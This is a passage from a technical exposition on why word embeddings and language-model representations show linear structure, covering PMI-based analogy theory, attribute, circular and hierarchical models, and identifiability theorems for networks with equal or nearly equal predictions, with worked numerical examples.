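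The proof can assume checkable properties of the vectors instead of the random draw. One is that Z is nearly constant. For vectors trained on Wikipedia, Arora and colleagues found that Z mostly stayed within 10% of its mean across 1,000 random directions. The theory also implies that the squared length of a word's vector grows linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and they found a correlation of 0.75 between the two.

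An accurate formula for PMI is not enough to explain analogies. The average error in fitting PMI was 17%, and testing whether four vectors form a parallelogram involves six inner products. The right answer usually beats the runner-up by less than that error. To explain analogies, Arora and colleagues assume that if a and b are related by R, as "man" and "woman" are, then for every word χ the ratio P(χ | a)/P(χ | b) equals a number that depends only on R and χ, times some noise. Taking logarithms gives one linear equation for v_a − v_b from each word in the vocabulary. With 300-dimensional vectors, their vocabulary of 68,430 words would give 68,430 equations for 300 unknowns. Solving these by least squares averages out most of the noise and multiplies the relative error by √(d/V), where d is the dimension and V is the vocabulary size. Here that is about 1/15. The theorem assumes that the noise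 shares no strong pattern with the word vectors, so an error that affected all royal words in the same way might not average out.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that word vectors with no preferred direction would give the PMI matrix d equal eigenvalues, but the real eigenvalues are spread widely. This seems right about the random draw, but it weakens the noise argument less, because that argument only needs the weakest direction to be at least a constant fraction as strong as the average. In Arora and colleagues' vectors, it was about a third as strong. The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that meaning enters the random-walk model only through the extra assumption about ratios and has no connection with the geometry of the hidden vectors.

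### Words as combinations of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues assume that each word is a list of d binary attributes, such as royal or not, and that every combination of attributes is a word. The ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) is a product with one factor per attribute, and each factor depends only on the two words' values for that attribute.

Take four equally frequent words with attributes s, which is +1 for male and −1 for female, and t, which is +1 for royal and −1 for common. Let the ratio for two words be

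(1 + 0.5ss′)(1 + 0.2tt′).

"King" and "man" share a sex but not a rank, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. For "king" and "queen" it is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and because ss′ and tt′ can only be 1 or −1, each term is exactly linear in them:

PMI = −0.164 + 0.549ss′ + 0.203tt′.

Vectors with coordinates s√0.549 and t√0.203 reproduce this, apart from a constant that is the same for every pair. Without the logarithm, the product expands to 1 + 0.5ss′ + 0.2tt′ + 0.1ss′tt′, and the last term needs an extra coordinate, st√0.1. The table leaves out the coordinate that all four words share.

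| Word | Attributes (s, t) | With the logarithm | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (0.741, 0.450) | (0.707, 0.447, 0.316) |
| queen | (−1, 1) | (−0.741, 0.450) | (−0.707, 0.447, −0.316) |
| man | (1, −1) | (0.741, −0.450) | (0.707, −0.447, −0.316) |
| woman | (−1, −1) | (−0.741, −0.450) | (−0.707, −0.447, 0.316) |

With the logarithm, king − man + woman is (−0.741, 0.450), which is exactly the vector for "queen". Without it, the sum is (−0.707, 0.447, 0.949). Its third coordinate differs from that of "queen" by 1.26, and the nearest of the four words is "woman".

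Korchinski and colleagues prove the general version, for any number of attributes of any strengths. Each of a word's coordinates from the PMI matrix is a constant plus a weighted sum of the word's attributes, so every analogy is an exact parallelogram. With enough dimensions, a linear probe can also recover every attribute without error, so the claim of linear structure holds in this model with ε = 0.

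They set out to explain four observations about real word vectors. First, the leading eigenvectors already separate aspects of meaning. In the model, each leading eigenvector corresponds to one attribute. Second, performance on analogies improves and then levels off as the number of dimensions grows. With too few dimensions, words that differ only in a missing attribute have the same vector. Once all the attributes are present, more dimensions don't help.

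Third, analogies work better with the logarithm. Without it, a product of strong attributes can take up a dimension before a weaker attribute does. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the product of the first two has strength 0.72 and comes before the third attribute. On Wikipedia, average accuracy on 19,544 analogy questions was higher with the logarithm.

The fourth observation comes from Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues, who removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" and found that the analogies survived, because other words carry the same information. In the model, with d attributes, deleting all the pairs that differ only in sex changes the matrix by at most about √(2^d), while its main eigenvalues are of order 2^d. With 20 attributes, the change is at most about a thousand, and the main eigenvalues are of order a million.

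The same comparison of sizes also applies to independent noise in the entries and to missing words. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words, which removes over 97% of the matrix's entries, and added noise. Analogy accuracy stayed high when the embeddings had at least 12 dimensions.

This model combines with the training result of Karkada and colleagues only approximately, because training leads to M\* and an exact parallelogram requires the logarithm. For the four words above, the coefficient of ss′tt′ is 0.008 in M\*, 0.1 in the plain ratio and zero in the logarithm. Replacing the plain ratio with M\* shrinks the extra coordinate from 0.316 to 0.09, and "queen" is again the nearest word. With two dimensions, the extra coordinate disappears and the parallelogram is exact. A full theorem would need to bound the difference between M\*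 and the logarithm for stronger attributes, where it is larger.

### How often real relations meet the condition

Under the attribute model, every relation forms a parallelogram, but in real word vectors some do not. GloVe's accuracy fell from 75% to under 30% on BATS, the larger analogy test. Within a single test, Arora and colleagues found that GloVe correctly answered 85% of questions about meaning but 65% of those about grammar.

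Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, connected such failures to the co-occurrence counts. They studied a simpler model that pulls the vectors of neighbouring words together and pushes other pairs apart. For words a and b, they listed the differences between the two words' rates of co-occurrence with each word in the vocabulary. They proved that if this list is ζ times the list for c and d, then v_a − v_b = ζ(v_c − v_d) for vectors scaled to length 1. The four vectors form a parallelogram when ζ = 1, and otherwise the two differences are parallel but unequal in length.

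In BATS, the lists for "prevent"/"preventing" and "follow"/"following" had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while those for "monkey"/"infant" and "fox"/"cub" had a similarity of 0.0001. The parallelogram rule found the right word for 65% of the analogies with a similarity of at least 0.9 and a ζ close to 1, compared with 27% of all BATS analogies.

I think the low score reflects a fact about language more than a failure of training. The words for young animals do not differ from the words for their parents in any consistent way that could show up in the counts. A theorem about analogies must therefore state its condition for each relation, and anyone applying it can check that condition on the corpus before training.

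### Circles and maps

Binary attributes cannot describe the time of year or a place on a map. In their later paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues instead give each word a position, and assume that the ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) depends only on the distance between the two words' positions. For the 12 months, each row of M\* is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. The first two non-constant ones are usually a cosine and a sine with a period of one year, and they place the months on a circle. The next two have a period of six months, and so on.

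The real co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Assuming an exponential falloff, the variance of the nth wave is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off and the year has length 2. With σ = 1, the yearly wave has 3.7 times the variance of the half-yearly one, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, and their waves have frequencies that are not whole numbers. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced and have no such formula, but eigenvectors computed from distances alone resembled those of real word vectors.

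A sum of many waves can approximate the month's number, which is not a linear function of the circle's two coordinates. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error of the best linear probe for position falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of coordinates the probe uses. In the limit of many evenly spaced words on a loop, two coordinates leave 39% of the variance in position unexplained, and 20 leave about 6%.

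A probe with as many coordinates as training words can fit any labels, so its accuracy on those words is uninformative. Karkada and colleagues trained probes to predict historical years. When the number of coordinates reached the number of training words, the training error fell to zero and the error on other years peaked.

The circle also appears when some of the counts are missing. They erased all the co-occurrences between months from a matrix for 25,000 words, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still put the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) They attribute this to other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach". If a hidden variable, the time of year, affects the frequency of many words, the main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of these words, whereas only 144 entries were erased. Adding a few strongly seasonal words was enough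 to recover the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

### Hierarchies

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, do the same for categories such as organism, animal and bird. They take the hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general ones. They assume that the entry of M\* for two words is positive, depends only on the number of links between them, and falls as that number grows. On WordNet nouns, the average entry does fall roughly exponentially, although individual pairs scatter around that average.

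For a tree in which every category splits into two, Nava and Wyart prove that every eigenvector is one of two kinds. The first kind depends only on a word's level in the tree. Each eigenvector of the second kind belongs to one split, such as plants against animals, and is zero outside that branch. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the first kind, and the leading eigenvectors for the splits are ordered from coarse to fine.

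In a tree of seven words, "organism" is above "plant" and "animal", "flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal". With the exponential curve that Nava and Wyart fitted, the four largest eigenvalues are about 3.5 for the overall level, 2.7 for plants against animals, and 1.8 each for flower against tree and bird against fish. The second coordinate is positive for every word on one side of the main split and negative for every word on the other, so a linear probe needs only that coordinate to tell plants from animals. The last two of these four eigenvalues are equal, so the data determine only the plane containing the directions for those two splits, not each direction separately.

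Nava and Wyart tested this on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet by measuring how far the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. The overlap was much higher than after shuffling the words. They computed their word2vec vectors from the eigenvectors of M\* instead of running word2vec, so this tests the assumption about co-occurrence but not the training result. Their second test used the trained unembeddings of Google's language model Gemma 2B, which also matched the predictions much better than the shuffled baseline.

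Park and colleagues later offered a competing explanation of hierarchical geometry. They started from the requirement that steering from "bird" to "fish" should not change the probability that the text is about an animal. It follows that the vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it, and they found approximately this in language models. If the two vectors were unrelated and equally long, "bird" minus "animal" would have a cosine of about −0.7 with "animal", not zero.

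Nava and Wyart ran the same test on vectors calculated purely from their fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosines were again close to zero, though not exactly zero even without noise. Word counts alone can therefore produce nearly perpendicular differences, so finding them in a model isn't evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy. The functional account could still be right, because a model could use geometry it got from the counts. The small nonzero cosines do suggest that a proof should aim for approximately right angles, not exact ones.

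### What does not carry over to a deep network

The training result depends on each word having a vector that can move freely. Changing the vector for "king" leaves every other vector where it was, and the loss depends only on inner products. In a transformer, the same weights compute the embeddings of all contexts, so changing them to improve one embedding moves the others. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the eigenvector picture to next-token prediction with a simplified model where every context has its own free vector. The exact training formulas it builds on also require a squared loss, whereas language models train on the log probability of the next token.

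The matrix of contexts and next tokens is also a problem because it is almost empty. Two common words occur together thousands of times in a large corpus, but a context of several hundred words usually occurs only once. A network's predictions for a new context therefore depend on how its architecture generalizes from similar ones, and the matrix's eigenvectors don't contain that information.

Inside a language model, a word's representation also changes with context. Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when the prompt makes it clear that "May" is the month. Their theory has no layers, so it cannot derive this. Nava and Wyart's success with Gemma's unembeddings is less surprising, because unembeddings, like word vectors, do not change with context and affect predictions only through inner products.

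## Comparing networks that make the same predictions

Researchers can write down the best solution for word vectors and examine it, but nobody can do that for a transformer. Researchers can still prove that if two transformers make exactly the same predictions, their final embeddings differ only by a linear map. The proof doesn't require knowing how either transformer computes its predictions. If networks have enough capacity to match the training distribution exactly, all those that reach the lowest possible loss make the same predictions, so the theorem applies to any two of them.

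### The proof

The theorem comes from *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020). It concerns two next-token predictors with M-dimensional embeddings. The first has embeddings λ(x) and unembeddings γ(y), and the second has λ′(x) and γ′(y). The two predictors are assumed to agree on the probability of every token after every context.

First, choose a reference token y₀. As before, dividing the probability of another token y by that of y₀ cancels the softmax denominators. The two networks have equal log-ratios, so

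λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = λ′(x)·(γ′(y) − γ′(y₀)).

Next, write this equation for M different tokens. Let L be the M × M matrix whose columns are the differences γ(y) − γ(y₀) for these tokens, and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second network. The M equations then become

Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x).

Finally, if L is invertible, multiply both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ:

λ(x) = Aλ′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

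The matrix A contains only unembeddings, so it is the same for every context.

In the invented example, "king" is at (1, 1), "queen" at (1, 0.5) and "banana" at (−1, 0). With "banana" as the reference token, the differences are (2, 1) for "king" and (2, 0.5) for "queen", so a context with embedding (a, b) has log-ratios 2a + b and 2a + 0.5b. If the differences in a second network are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its log-ratios are the two coordinates of its context embedding. That embedding must therefore be (2a + b, 2a + 0.5b) if the two networks make the same predictions. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, 0.5) converts every context embedding in the first network to the corresponding one in the second. For example, it converts (1, 2) to (4, 3).

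Inverting L uses one half of the diversity condition, that the unembedding differences span all M dimensions. The other half is that the embeddings also span all M dimensions. This makes A invertible, because otherwise the vectors Aλ′(x) could not span them. It also follows that the unembedding differences of the two networks are related by the inverse transpose of A. Roeder and colleagues assume that both L and L′ are invertible. A later version in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) needs the diversity condition for only one of the networks.

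The condition requires at least M + 1 tokens. A classifier with ten classes has only nine differences, so it cannot meet the condition in a layer with more than nine dimensions. The language model GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it can meet the condition but is not guaranteed to. Roeder and colleagues argue that random initial weights almost never give linearly dependent vectors, but training changes the vectors. Near-dependence also matters in practice, because if L nearly flattens some direction, its inverse magnifies small disagreements between the two networks' predictions in that direction.

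When the theorem applies, the matrix A is a change of coordinates, so every linear probe on one network has a counterpart on the other that gives the same readings. The smallest error that a linear probe can achieve is therefore the same in both networks, for any feature. This provides part of a guarantee, because a proof that this smallest error is at most ε in one network with perfect predictions covers all such networks, whatever their random starting weights. The networks can have different numbers of layers, because the theorem's proof uses only the last step of the calculation.

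### When some directions do not affect the predictions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which diversity fails. Three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to all three logits, so it cancels in the softmax. A second network can have the same unembeddings but add a rapidly oscillating cosine to the first coordinate of its embeddings. It makes the same predictions, but no linear map converts one set of embeddings into the other.

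A feature stored in the first coordinate could thus be linearly decodable in one network and not in the other. Such a direction can store information unrelated to the text. For example, Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, constructs a perfect next-token predictor that stores a random walk there.

Marconato and colleagues discard the parts of the embeddings and unembedding differences that cannot affect the predictions. Let F be the span of the embeddings and G the span of the unembedding differences. What remains of the embeddings lies in the projection of G onto F, and what remains of the unembedding differences lies in the projection of F onto G. For example, if F is spanned by the first two coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space and G by the first and third, only the first axis matters.

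They prove that two networks make the same predictions exactly when their relevant parts are connected by invertible linear maps chosen to preserve the inner products. The networks can have different numbers of dimensions, but their relevant parts must have the same number, which the predictions determine. If a network with 1,000 dimensions and one with 2,000 make identical predictions, at least half of the larger network's dimensions have no effect on those predictions.

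### Linear properties that all or none of the networks have

It follows that some linear properties depend only on the predictions. Take the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" and the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that the relevant parts of these differences are parallel exactly when there is a non-zero number β such that, for every context x,

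log [P(easy | x) / P(easiest | x)] = β log [P(lucky | x) / P(luckiest | x)].

This equation contains only probabilities, so among networks that make the same predictions, either all satisfy it or none do.

A network that matches the training distribution has parallel differences if and only if the odds in the training text are proportional in this way. Real text can satisfy the equation only approximately, because a context that breaks off in the middle of a film title containing "lucky" changes the odds for one pair of words and not for the other. The equation also doesn't depend on meaning, so, as Marconato and colleagues point out, the differences between random strings of characters could be parallel too.

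A similar theorem covers questions about a text. Let s be a text and q the question "Is the text written in English?" The network represents q linearly if the part of its embedding of "s followed by q" that determines the answer is a linear function, plus a constant, of its embedding of s alone. A linear probe on the embedding of s can then predict how likely the network is to answer "yes" rather than "no" to q. If the directions involved lie in the relevant parts of the embeddings and unembeddings, either all networks with the same predictions represent q linearly or none do.

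This approach does not assume latent factors, but the probe predicts the network's own answer. If the network often labels Dutch as English, the probe will too.

Real networks have more linear structure than these theorems imply. Outside the relevant part, two networks with the same predictions can differ by any amount, and parallel differences need not stay parallel. Yet researchers regularly see parallel differences when they plot whole vectors along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Large distortions outside the relevant part would dominate such a plot. Marconato and colleagues suggest that diversity may happen to hold at the dimensions that engineers choose, or that the architecture or training algorithm may make less distorted networks more likely. Their theorem does not distinguish between these explanations, and they leave open why linear properties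 arise at all.

### Agreement without meaning

Next-token predictors can agree perfectly without representing what the data are about, as with the straight line fitted to nonlinear data. Suppose that the next token is always "hot" or "cold", and that the log-odds between them are 3 cos θ, where θ is the time of year as an angle measured from mid-July. Every perfect network with a one-dimensional embedding must then store a multiple of cos θ, so all these networks agree up to a scaling factor. The diversity condition also holds. But mid-April and mid-October have the same embedding, so no probe of any kind can distinguish spring from autumn.

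Training text that also contained "blossom" and "harvest" could supply the missing coordinate, if the network had a second dimension for it. A theorem can therefore guarantee that a network represents the seasons only if it includes an assumption about how the seasons affect the text. Roeder and colleagues' theorem makes no such assumption, so it gives statistical but not structural identifiability.

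### Nearly equal predictions

No two trained language models make exactly the same predictions. Training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and even the minimum may not match the training distribution. Marconato and colleagues attribute this possible mismatch to the network's fixed number of dimensions, which limits the distributions it can express, and to softmax, which gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability even though some never occur in real text.

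A useful theorem must therefore cover predictions that are only close. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is the average over contexts of

Σ P(y | x) log [P(y | x) / P′(y | x)], where the sum runs over all tokens y.

KL divergence is a natural choice for comparing predictions because a network's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence between the training distribution and the network's predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from any linear relation.

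Their construction swaps clusters of embeddings, and an example with four labels in two dimensions shows how. In the table, each picture's embedding has length 1 and depends only on the picture's label. Each label's unembedding has length ρ and points in the same direction as the embedding of pictures with that label.

| Label | Embedding in the first network | Embedding in the second network |
|---|---|---|
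| cat | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| ship | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| truck | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The second network has "dog" and "ship" swapped. "Cat" and "ship" are therefore opposite each other in the first network but not in the second. Linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

In both networks the correct label has a logit of ρ, its two neighbours have 0, and the opposite label has −ρ. With ρ = 3, the correct label gets a probability of 91% and the KL divergence between the networks is 0.13. With ρ = 12, the probability is 99.999% and the KL divergence is 0.00007. Only the unembeddings grow between ρ = 3 and ρ = 12, and the embeddings stay the same.

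This destroys the kind of linear structure that interpretability researchers look for. In the first network, the sum of the two coordinates is 1 for both animals and −1 for both vehicles, so a linear probe detects animals perfectly. In the second network, the animals are at the top and bottom and the vehicles at the left and right. Both groups average to the origin, so the best linear fit to the label "animal" is a constant equal to the label's mean. The error is zero in the first network and equals the label's full variance in the second, although the two networks make almost identical predictions.

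The networks assign different probabilities to very unlikely labels. With ρ = 12, the probability that a picture of a cat shows a dog is about 6 in a million under the first network and about 4 in 100 billion under the second. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 12. The proof of exact agreement relies on such logarithms, however small the probabilities are. KL divergence weights each difference in logarithms by the label's probability, so this difference adds very little to the divergence.

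The swap also depends on having few dimensions relative to the number of labels. In three dimensions, the four labels could be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and every exchange of corners would be a rotation or a reflection. Nielsen and colleagues have a separate construction for that case, and language models have many more tokens than dimensions anyway.

A better objection is that language is less certain than these labels, but it applies only to plausible tokens. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", several tokens are plausible, and a small KL divergence keeps the ratios between their probabilities accurate. Most of the vocabulary is implausible after any given context, though, and a token with a probability of one in a million can have a log-probability error of 1 while adding less than a millionth to the KL divergence.

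### Measuring the disagreement

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of networks built by swapping clusters. They compared the embeddings by canonical correlation, which finds a direction in each network such that the readings along the two directions are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The average is 1 when the embeddings are related by an invertible linear map. In the four-label example it is 0.5, because one pair of directions has a correlation of 1 and the other has a correlation of 0.

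In the simulation, the KL divergence fell almost to zero as the unembeddings grew, while the correlation stayed near zero. The last column gives a distance that Nielsen and colleagues propose as a replacement for KL divergence.

| Length of unembeddings, ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Replacement distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
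| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

They also found swapped clusters in image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was 0.55. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other.

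This pair shows that networks with equal losses can have different embeddings. Their predictions differed too much to show whether the same is true of networks with nearly equal predictions, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.13, higher than in any row of the table. Two dimensions is also an extreme restriction. Ten clusters arranged around a circle have only two neighbours each, so training can preserve only some of the similarities between classes.

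### A distance that controls the embeddings

The replacement distance follows from the proof for exact equality. If the log-ratios of two networks differ, the equation λ(x) = Aλ′(x) gains an error term that depends only on those differences. An error that is the same for every input only shifts the embeddings by a constant. Variation in the error across inputs disrupts the linear relation, so Nielsen and colleagues measure the error's standard deviation.

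For networks with predictions p and p′, let s(y) be the standard deviation of log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] over inputs x, and let s′(y) be the same quantity for p′. The main term of the distance is

t₁ = the maximum over y of SD[log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y)],

where SD is the standard deviation over inputs. The maximum also includes the same expression with y₀ in place of y inside the two logarithms. A second term, t₂, exchanges the roles of inputs and tokens. The full distance is

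max(t₁, t₂, κt₃, κt₄),

where t₃ is the largest difference between s(y) and s′(y), t₄ is the corresponding quantity for inputs, and κ is a small positive constant. The last two terms ensure that the distance is zero only for identical predictions.

The distance is small only if the two networks' log-probabilities rise and fall together across inputs for almost every token, including improbable ones. Dividing by s(y) also removes the effect of longer unembeddings. In the four-label example, ρ multiplies both the log-ratios and their standard deviations, so it cancels from t₁ and t₂, which are the same for ρ = 3 and ρ = 12.

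Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. They measure it between Lᵀλ(x) and L′ᵀλ′(x), the lists of log-ratios, from which an invertible linear map recovers the embeddings. They also proved the corresponding bound for unembeddings. The theorem requires a stronger form of diversity, in which L is invertible for every choice of M tokens from a set of all tokens but one.

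The bound is informative only if 2Mε is less than 1. For a language model with M = 4,096, ε must therefore be below about 0.00012. Since ε is measured in standard deviations of the log-ratios, the two networks would have to agree to within about 0.01% of a standard deviation, even for the worst-matched token. For the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks, ε must be below 0.25, but the distance between the pair described above was about 1.55, so the bound was uninformative.

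Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. In their experiments, the dissimilarity grew more slowly than the distance, and they conjecture that a smaller, suitably diverse set of labels would be enough. But even with a tighter bound, training could lower the KL divergence from the data without lowering the replacement distance, as their counterexample shows. Completing the argument for nearly optimal networks would require showing that the training algorithm also makes the log-ratios for improbable labels agree.

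### How closely trained networks agree

Experiments suggest that training often makes networks' representations more similar than the loss requires. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle from an axis. They used 20 random initializations for each width from 16 to 256 units and kept the networks that were over 90% accurate. The replacement distances between wider networks were smaller and varied less, and their representations were more similar.

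Roeder and colleagues had already found the same trend in networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 photographs. The correlation between training runs rose as training progressed, as the amount of data grew, and as the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192. If this trend continues at larger scales, the swapped clusters may be mainly a problem of small networks. But the evidence comes from simple tasks, and neither experiment shows that the remaining disagreement would vanish.

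Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers correlated much more strongly with each other than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but does not test it directly, because the theorem assumes models with the same embedding size and the same predictions, and the four models differ in both.

Nelson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with two training runs of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The runs had the same architecture and training data. They fitted maps from one run's representations, taken just before the output, to the other's, then divided the average error by the largest distance between any two representations.

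| Type of map | Error |
|---|---|
| Any linear map | 0.131 |
| Rotation or reflection, with one overall scaling factor | 0.150 |
| Reordering of coordinates, with changes of sign | 0.219 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment excellent, but their error of 0.131 is hard to judge because it is scaled by the largest distance between two representations. That distance can be much greater than a typical one, so the error may be a large fraction of the typical distance. The best linear map lowered the error by only 40% compared with the best reordering of coordinates. For two pairs of masked autoencoders, image models that learn to fill in missing patches, the reduction was about 80%, even though Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not cover those representations. Nelson and colleagues also measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, which understates the error most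 for the linear map because it has the most adjustable numbers.

The small gap between the first two rows is more surprising, because the loss does not determine the angles between representations. A rotation or reflection with a single scaling factor did almost as well as an arbitrary linear map, so these angles were roughly similar in the two runs.

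## Tying the representation to the factors behind the data

Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the latent factors. Proving it requires an assumption about how those factors produce the data, and the theorem's value depends largely on whether that assumption is believable.

### Why data alone are not enough

Suppose a program draws a ball from two independent factors, its size z₁ and its brightness z₂, each scaled to have a standard Gaussian distribution. We can rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by 1.5r² radians, where r is its distance from the origin, and call the result (z₁′, z₂′). The point (1, 0) moves to about (0.07, 1.00), so a large ball of average brightness gets roughly the coordinates that a bright ball of average size had before.

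The new factors are again independent standard Gaussians, because that distribution is the same in every direction and the remixing only turns each circle about its centre. The remixing is also reversible. A second program could therefore take the new factors, undo the turn and draw the ball, and its pictures would have exactly the same distribution as the first program's. No number of pictures would reveal which program drew them. But the best linear probe for z₁ explains only 1% of its variance if it has to use the new factors. (For a turn of br²/2 radians the share is 1/(1 + b²)², and here b = 3.)

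The same trick works for any independent continuous factors, since we can transform each one to be Gaussian, apply the rotation, and then transform the results back to the original distributions. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovering independent factors from an unrestricted nonlinear mixture has infinitely many solutions. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, as a result, the separate factors cannot be learned from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

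A theorem can get around the problem either by assuming that the training algorithm has extra information, such as which inputs are related, or by restricting the function that turns factors into data.

### Pairs of related inputs

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar vectors to unrelated ones. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that pairs of related inputs can supply the missing information.

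Their data model puts the latent vector z on a sphere of radius 1, with every position equally likely. An unknown function g turns z into the input x and never turns two latent vectors into the same input. The latent vector z̃ of a related input has a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so related inputs tend to have nearby latent vectors, and a larger κ brings them closer. The network f produces vectors that all have the same length. For a related pair x and x̃ and M unrelated inputs x⁻, the loss is

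−log [E(x̃) / (E(x̃) + Σ E(x⁻))], where E(u) = exp(f(x)·f(u)/τ) and τ is a constant.

As M grows, this loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of related inputs and the one that the network's inner products imply. If the network is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal. This equality makes f(x)·f(x̃) a constant multiple of z·z̃ for every pair.

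It follows that f(x) is linear in z. The latent coordinate axes are at right angles and equally long, so the network's vectors for them are too. The inner product of f(x) with the vector for the ith axis is proportional to zᵢ. Therefore f(x) has the same coordinates as z, apart from a rotation or reflection and an overall scale. Unlike the theorem for next-token predictors, this theorem determines angles in addition to linear decodability.

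The related pairs rule out remixings like the one for the ball. The counterpart on a sphere rotates each circle of latitude by a different angle. This keeps the distribution of z uniform but changes the distances between points at different latitudes, and the pairs contain information about those distances.

The most doubtful assumption is that related inputs differ equally in all latent directions. Two crops of a photograph may differ greatly in the position of a dog, but cropping does not change the dog into another kind of object. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption without access to the true factors.

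Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a version for factors that fill a convex region such as a box. Its loss is based on distances, and if the loss and the data use the same kind of distance, the representation recovers the factors up to an affine map. For some kinds of distance, each coordinate of the representation corresponds to a single factor. But for real pairs, neither the right distance nor the factors are known.

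### Class labels

Real data probably form clusters instead of spreading evenly over a sphere. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) assumes such clusters and uses ordinary classification. Each class c has a central unit vector v_c, and the latent vectors of its members have a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). As before, g maps different latent vectors to different inputs. The paper proves that if an encoder f with a linear classifier on top reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, then f(x) is a linear function of z.

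If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = κ(v_c − v_c′)·z.

A perfect classifier's log-odds are linear in f(x) and must equal the true log-odds for every pair of classes. The rest of the proof is the same as for two networks with equal predictions, including the diversity condition, except that the true latent vector replaces the second network's embedding.

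The theorem requires at least d + 1 classes for d dimensions, with widely spread central vectors. The labels must also depend on every factor. If all the central vectors have the same value for some factor, that factor cancels from the log-odds, and a perfect classifier need not represent it. This requirement is the hardest to believe for photographs, because a dog's position in the frame has little to do with its breed. The model also assumes that members of a class scatter equally in all directions around its central vector.

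### Concepts that determine the next token

Text needs discrete factors, so Jiang and colleagues model it with m binary concepts, which may depend on one another. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open, and it affects the next token only through the concepts it fixes. Every combination of values has its own token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves sex open, so the next token is "king" or "queen" depending on the value of sex.

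Their theorem concerns a next-token predictor and a single concept. It assumes that for any two tokens that differ only in that concept, and any context that leaves the concept open, the predicted log-odds between the tokens equal the overall log-odds of the concept. The unembedding differences for the concept are then parallel after projection onto the span of those contexts' embeddings. This follows because each predicted log-odds is the inner product of a context's embedding and an unembedding difference. All the differences therefore have the same inner product with each of those embeddings, so their projections are equal.

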